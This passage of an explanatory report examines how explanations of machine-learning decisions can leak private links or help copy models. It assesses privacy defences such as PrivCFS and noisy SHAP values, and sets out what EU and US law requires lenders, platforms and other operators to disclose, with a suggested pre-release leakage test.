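Adding noise to the graph caused the errors described above, but the resulting advice still worked more often than PrivCFS's. The comparison isn't exact, because PrivCFS is allowed to remove only two links and three features, while the other methods can make larger changes. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the graph and then limited the explainer to the same list as PrivCFS, none of its advice for borderline papers worked.

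Randomized response on the graph did very well for random papers because it barely changed the graph. In its standard form at ε = 7.2, it adds or removes a link for about one pair of papers in 1,340. This version of Cora has 5,278 links, so the noisy graph would lose about four of them and gain about 2,730 false ones, leaving two-thirds of its links real. The privacy guarantee is valid, but a budget of 7.2 is loose enough to permit publishing almost the entire graph.

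### The public snapshot and the audit

PrivCFS also needs a public snapshot of the graph. In the experiments, the versions with a privacy guarantee used snapshots containing 50% or 70% of the links. The guarantee covers only what the explanation adds to the snapshot. Links in the snapshot are not protected, and an attacker can use them to guess others through homophily. The researchers simulated the snapshot by picking links at random from the private graph, which would need its own privacy budget in a real service. A platform that already publishes some of its links, or has an old public version of the graph, would give up much less privacy.

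A feature list alone can't replace the snapshot. When PrivCFS could hide features but not delete links, none of its suggestions for borderline papers worked.

The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is also very loose. Since e^8 is about 2,981, it allows an attacker who starts at even odds to become 99.97% certain that a link exists. Confidence in the method's privacy must therefore come mostly from measurements of what it leaks.

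For each dataset, the researchers took 80 pairs of graphs that differed in one link near the explained paper and calculated the exact probability of every possible explanation. The best possible attack had an average AUC of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.59. The largest ratio between an explanation's probabilities under the two graphs in a pair was 35.3, far below 2,981. An attacker who started at even odds and saw that explanation would still become 97% certain which graph it came from. The low AUC indicates that such revealing explanations are rare.

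The missing link made no difference to any candidate's score on 91% of the pairs from Cora and 96% of those from CiteSeer. This may be partly because the advice rarely works. If no candidate changes the prediction with or without the link, all the scores stay the same and the explanation reveals nothing about the link, but it is also useless to the person who asked for it.

The audit considered one explanation at a time, so it couldn't detect what an attacker could learn by combining the small differences between several explanations. Under the simplest accounting, explaining 16 people who are all close to the same link would raise the link's privacy budget from 8 to 128.

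## Deciding what to disclose under the law and in practice

Most of these protections make explanations less precise, so an operator needs to know how precise its explanations must be. Papers on attacks often assume that the law requires feature scores. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, describe the scores for moderation decisions in their ReconXF scenario as "required for transparency". In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) write that transparency rules in finance mean using tools such as TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees.

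The main laws in Europe and the United States ask for reasons instead. The toy lender could write to its applicant with £30,000 and two missed payments:

> We refused your application because you have missed two payments and your income of £30,000 is too low to make up for them. With the same payment record, you would have qualified on an income of £50,000.

With small additions, this would probably satisfy each of the rules below that covers individual decisions.

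### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone credit. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

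Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency told CK that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

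An expert advising the Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer. Disclosing all this would require the toy lender to hand over its whole model and information about other applicants.

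Instead of adopting this list, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

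The same reasoning counts against sending people a bare list of SHAP values. Allana and colleagues note that researchers find feature-based explanations useful, but end users find them hard to understand. A lender that sent Nadia 40 signed decimals might leak her data without explaining its decision.

The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual, which can reveal a model's boundary. The lender can reduce this leak by rounding up to the next £10,000. Its applicant, who would qualify at exactly £45,000, would be told £50,000, which is still enough to qualify. An attacker who knows the rounding rule learns only that the boundary lies between £40,000 and £50,000, though further applications would narrow this down.

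Random noise in an explanation is harder to reconcile with the duty to explain the principles "actually applied". In the noisy masks described earlier, only about one in 80 marked features came from the original explanation. A company that gave people such reasons would probably breach this duty. Noise added during training is less of a problem, because the company can truthfully explain the noisy model that made the decision.

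### When a company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if granting it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this blanket exception. A company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person receives.

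The toy lender could therefore send the applicant its short reason and, in a dispute, send the formula to the authority. Only a few officials would then see the formula, rather than every applicant, as in the privileged-access route described earlier. The GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy. Protection in court is less uniform. The EU's trade secrets directive lets judges restrict access to documents and hearings, but the provision the Court quoted covers cases about the theft or misuse of trade secrets. In a data protection case, confidentiality may depend on national procedure.

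A company must also take reasonable steps to keep information secret for it to count as a trade secret. A company that gives exact gradients to anyone who asks may find it harder to show that it took such steps.

These rules could change because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The amendments were still a proposal on 17 November, when Turki reported on them in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

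### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, can also cover decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit scoring and hiring, except those for critical infrastructure.

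The credit-scoring entry in Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the fraud model that Gul and Homayounvala studied would probably fall outside Article 86. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (activemind.legal), so the GDPR would normally cover a fully automated refusal.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A later amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III. The amending law on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change.

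Article 86 may still have little effect before December 2027. The article that defines high-risk systems has been postponed, so a company could argue that no system qualifies yet. Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, also exempts systems already in service when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a literal reading, a private lender that launched its model in November 2027 and never redesigned it might never have to comply with Article 86.

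BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a broad interpretation of that right. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, wants explanations to contain enough information for people to spot breaches of the law, such as poor human oversight, and wants companies to provide them without waiting for a request. These proposals for official guidelines concern facts about how a company used its system, which the company can disclose without publishing feature scores.

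### Platforms and American lenders

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must give the facts it relied on, the law or rule that the user broke, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible. Platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database. The submission form has a field for whether the platform used automation but none for feature scores.

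Under a separate rule in the Act, platforms must set out in their terms of service the most significant criteria that decide what they recommend to users, and the reasons for the criteria's relative importance. A general description is enough, so platforms don't have to explain each recommendation.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out vague answers such as "you did not reach a qualifying score". The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

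A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does require lenders to disclose a number. A lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit score from a consumer report must disclose that overall score and the main factors behind it, but not a score for each feature.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Would a short verbal reason be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person, on request | Probably, if it is true and identifies the data that the company used |
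| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | Probably, if it also describes the AI system's role |
| Digital Services Act, statement of reasons | The user, with a copy for the public database | Yes, if it covers the facts, the rule, automation and appeals |
| Digital Services Act, recommendations | Everyone, in the terms of service | Yes, as a general description of the main criteria |
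| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The applicant | Yes, if it gives the specific main reasons |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The applicant | Only together with the credit score and details of its source |

Reasons given in words can still help someone copy a model. Suppose the toy lender compares each applicant with the average one and lists first the reason that lowered the score more. For someone with two missed payments, the missed payments lower the score by 0.5 points, and income lowers it by 0.02 points for every £1,000 below £40,000. The order of the reasons therefore changes at an income of £15,000. An attacker who knows the averages could find this income to the nearest £1,000 with about six applications, and learn that one missed payment affects the score as much as £25,000 of income.

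One report with SHAP values would give the attacker the same ratio. The lender could hide it by always listing reasons in a fixed order, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the factors behind a credit score to be listed in order of importance.

### A social network explains a suspension

Suppose a graph neural network flags an account for taking part in coordinated harassment, and the platform suspends it. The platform has several options:

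| What the platform sends the user | Leak that remains | Enough for a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours that influenced the result | Other people's links, and perhaps the fact that the platform flagged them | Only if it also gives the facts and the rule |
| Exact feature scores | Hidden links, if someone collects many users' scores; details of the model | Only if it also gives the facts and the rule |
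| A coarse reason | Hints about who belongs to the same group | Yes, if it is specific enough to appeal against |
| Nothing | Links that an attacker can infer from the model's predictions | No, with exceptions such as deceptive bulk advertising |

The user already knows her own friends, but the GNN may also use her friends' links to other people. An attacker could create an account, befriend a target and break the rules on purpose. If the platform then listed the most influential neighbours, the attacker might see some of the target's other friends.

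The risk from feature scores depends on how many explanations an attacker can collect. The attack that reached an AUC of 0.984 on Cora compared explanations for many nodes. A user who receives only her own scores can't do this unless users pool their scores or someone steals the platform's archive. In the ReconXF scenario, the platform makes everyone's scores available, which the Digital Services Act does not require. But a platform that added scores to its statements of reasons would risk putting a similar collection in the public database.

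A coarse reason might read: "You and other accounts repeatedly sent abusive messages to the same person. This breaks our rule on harassment. An automated system detected it. You can appeal." If the platform chooses from a fixed list of reasons, two users who receive the same reason may belong to the same group.

Suppose that 50% of linked pairs share a reason, compared with 5% of unlinked pairs. Guessing that pairs with the same reason are linked would have an AUC of 0.725. But if one pair in 675 is linked, as in Cora, only about 1.5% of the guessed links would be real.

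Reasons that mention other accounts need more care. If the platform tells a user with only one contact that it suspended her partly because of her contacts, it reveals that it finds that person suspicious. It could avoid this by giving such reasons only when they could refer to many people. If it has no other truthful reason to give, staff could look for evidence in the user's own behaviour before the platform suspends her.

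The best choice here is to give the user the coarse reason and reserve the scores and neighbours for staff who handle appeals. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on appeals, and those staff may need more detail than the user does. Someone with internal access could still misuse or leak the records.

### A drug-screening service explains a prediction

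None of these rules requires a company to explain a prediction about a molecule, because the prediction isn't a decision about a person. Customers may still need an explanation. For example, the OECD's principles for validating models that predict chemical properties call for a mechanistic interpretation where possible. The company can decide how much detail to sell and on what terms.

| What the customer receives | Leak that remains |
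|---|---|
| Scores for every atom on every query | The order of the atoms, which EGSteal uses to copy the model, and possibly the model's raw class score |
| A ranking of the atoms | Everything that EGSteal needs from the explanation |
| Three highlighted atoms, without a ranking | Part of the order |
| Exact scores for a few compounds, under contract | Copying by customers who break the contract or combine their results; stolen reports |
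| Predictions only | Copying from predictions |

Highlighting only the top three atoms in a 30-atom molecule reveals at most 12 bits of information, because there are 4,060 ways to choose them. A full ranking reveals up to 108 bits. A chemist would still see where to start changing the molecule. An attacker would learn that each highlighted atom ranks above the 27 unhighlighted ones, which gives 81 of the 435 pairwise comparisons that EGSteal could use with a full ranking. It's unclear how much these 81 comparisons would improve a copy of the model.

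Limiting the number of detailed explanations each customer can get would also help. In the tests on NCI1, EGSteal used about 490 queries. If each customer could get exact scores for only 50 compounds, ten customers would have to work together to collect that many explanations. A chemist with a few promising compounds might never reach the limit.

Contracts matter because trade secret law often permits reverse engineering. EU law generally allows people to discover a secret by testing a product they lawfully have, unless they have accepted a valid restriction. US federal law doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper way to obtain a secret. The service's contract should therefore forbid customers from training copies of the model on its answers. Enforcing that ban is harder, since the watermark described earlier usually disappeared when researchers trained a new model on the original's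 predictions.

The contract should protect the customer too. A report that highlights atoms in an unpublished compound contains the compound's structure, so anyone who stole the service's archived reports could learn what its customers were developing.

If the service trained its model on valuable private assays, it could sensibly show three highlighted atoms by default and provide exact scores under contract. A service whose model repeats well-known chemistry has less to lose and could offer exact scores more freely.

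### A check before release

An operator can measure these leaks before releasing anything. Oksuz and colleagues list ten things that researchers should report when they test attacks using explanations. Adapted for an operator, the list suggests this procedure:

1. **Name the asset and the recipient.** The asset might be the links between users or the model itself. State who requests the explanation, whose data it describes, who the attacker is and how the attacker obtains it.
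2. **Fix the attacker's knowledge and query budget.** Specify what similar data the attacker has, how many requests they can make and how many explanations each request returns.
3. **Run the same attack with and without the explanation.** Keep everything else the same, so that the difference measures marginal leakage. Also run the best available attack that uses no explanations.
4. **Report results at low false-positive rates and realistic base rates.** For a copied model, plot agreement against the number of queries instead.
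5. **Repeat the test against an attacker who knows the protection.** Let the attacker retrain on protected explanations and combine several of them.
6. **Record what remains exposed.** Include the people or records at greatest risk and any routes that the test did not cover.

Suppose a platform tests an attack on 1,000 linked pairs and 999,000 unlinked pairs, and sets its false-positive rate at 0.1%. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

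| What the platform releases | Links found | Unlinked pairs wrongly flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| Decisions and coarse reasons | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| Decisions and exact feature scores | 300 | 999 | 23% |

Exact scores add 25 percentage points to the share of links found. Coarse reasons add one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance with only 1,000 links. The platform could reasonably release the coarse reasons, but it shouldn't claim that they leak nothing.

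The extra attack in step 3 shows whether withholding explanations would help. If a better attack without explanations also found 300 links, the platform would need to protect its predictions as well.

Gul and Homayounvala's experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure. Their membership attack on SHAP values was 61.67% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members, and they define leakage as the difference from 50%. This measures the attack's advantage over guessing, but not how much it gains over the same attack using only predictions. If the attack was equally accurate for members and non-members, and only 1% of candidates were members, just 1.6% of the people it flagged would be members.

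The test set also contained only 600 non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack would flag fewer than one of them on average, so the test can't measure performance at that rate. With 100,000 non-members, the attack would flag an average of 100.

The proposed protection shows what to look for in step 5. It limits the overall magnitude of each list of SHAP values, then adds random noise using a fixed seed so that others can reproduce the experiment. A fixed seed would be unsafe in a live service, because an attacker who learned it could generate the same noise and subtract it.

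The privacy budget needs checking too. Gul and Homayounvala limit the Euclidean length of each list of scores to 0.8 and report a budget of ε = 1.2. But Laplace noise has to be scaled to the total change across all the scores, which could be as large as 1.6 × √40, or about 10.1, with 40 features. If the noise has a scale of 0.8/1.2, as their description suggests, the guaranteed budget for one explanation is about 15, which is very weak protection.

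Oksuz and colleagues also recommend reporting how results vary between records. If an attack works only on a selected group, the tester should report how large the group is and whether a real attacker could identify it.

### What companies are known to do

There is little public evidence that companies test explanations for leakage in this way before releasing them. Oksuz and colleagues wrote their list for researchers. The access controls and storage limits described earlier are only proposals, as is Allana and colleagues' recommendation to give different users different levels of access.

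More is publicly known about what companies disclose. For example, Google and Microsoft offered Shapley values to business customers in 2022, and Dun & Bradstreet described equal weights to CK.

These examples differ partly because their recipients have different needs. A developer who pays for Shapley values can use them to debug a model, while someone refused a phone contract needs to know what went wrong and how to challenge it. An attack on the developer's explanations is therefore weak evidence about how risky it is to give the applicant the reasons the law requires.
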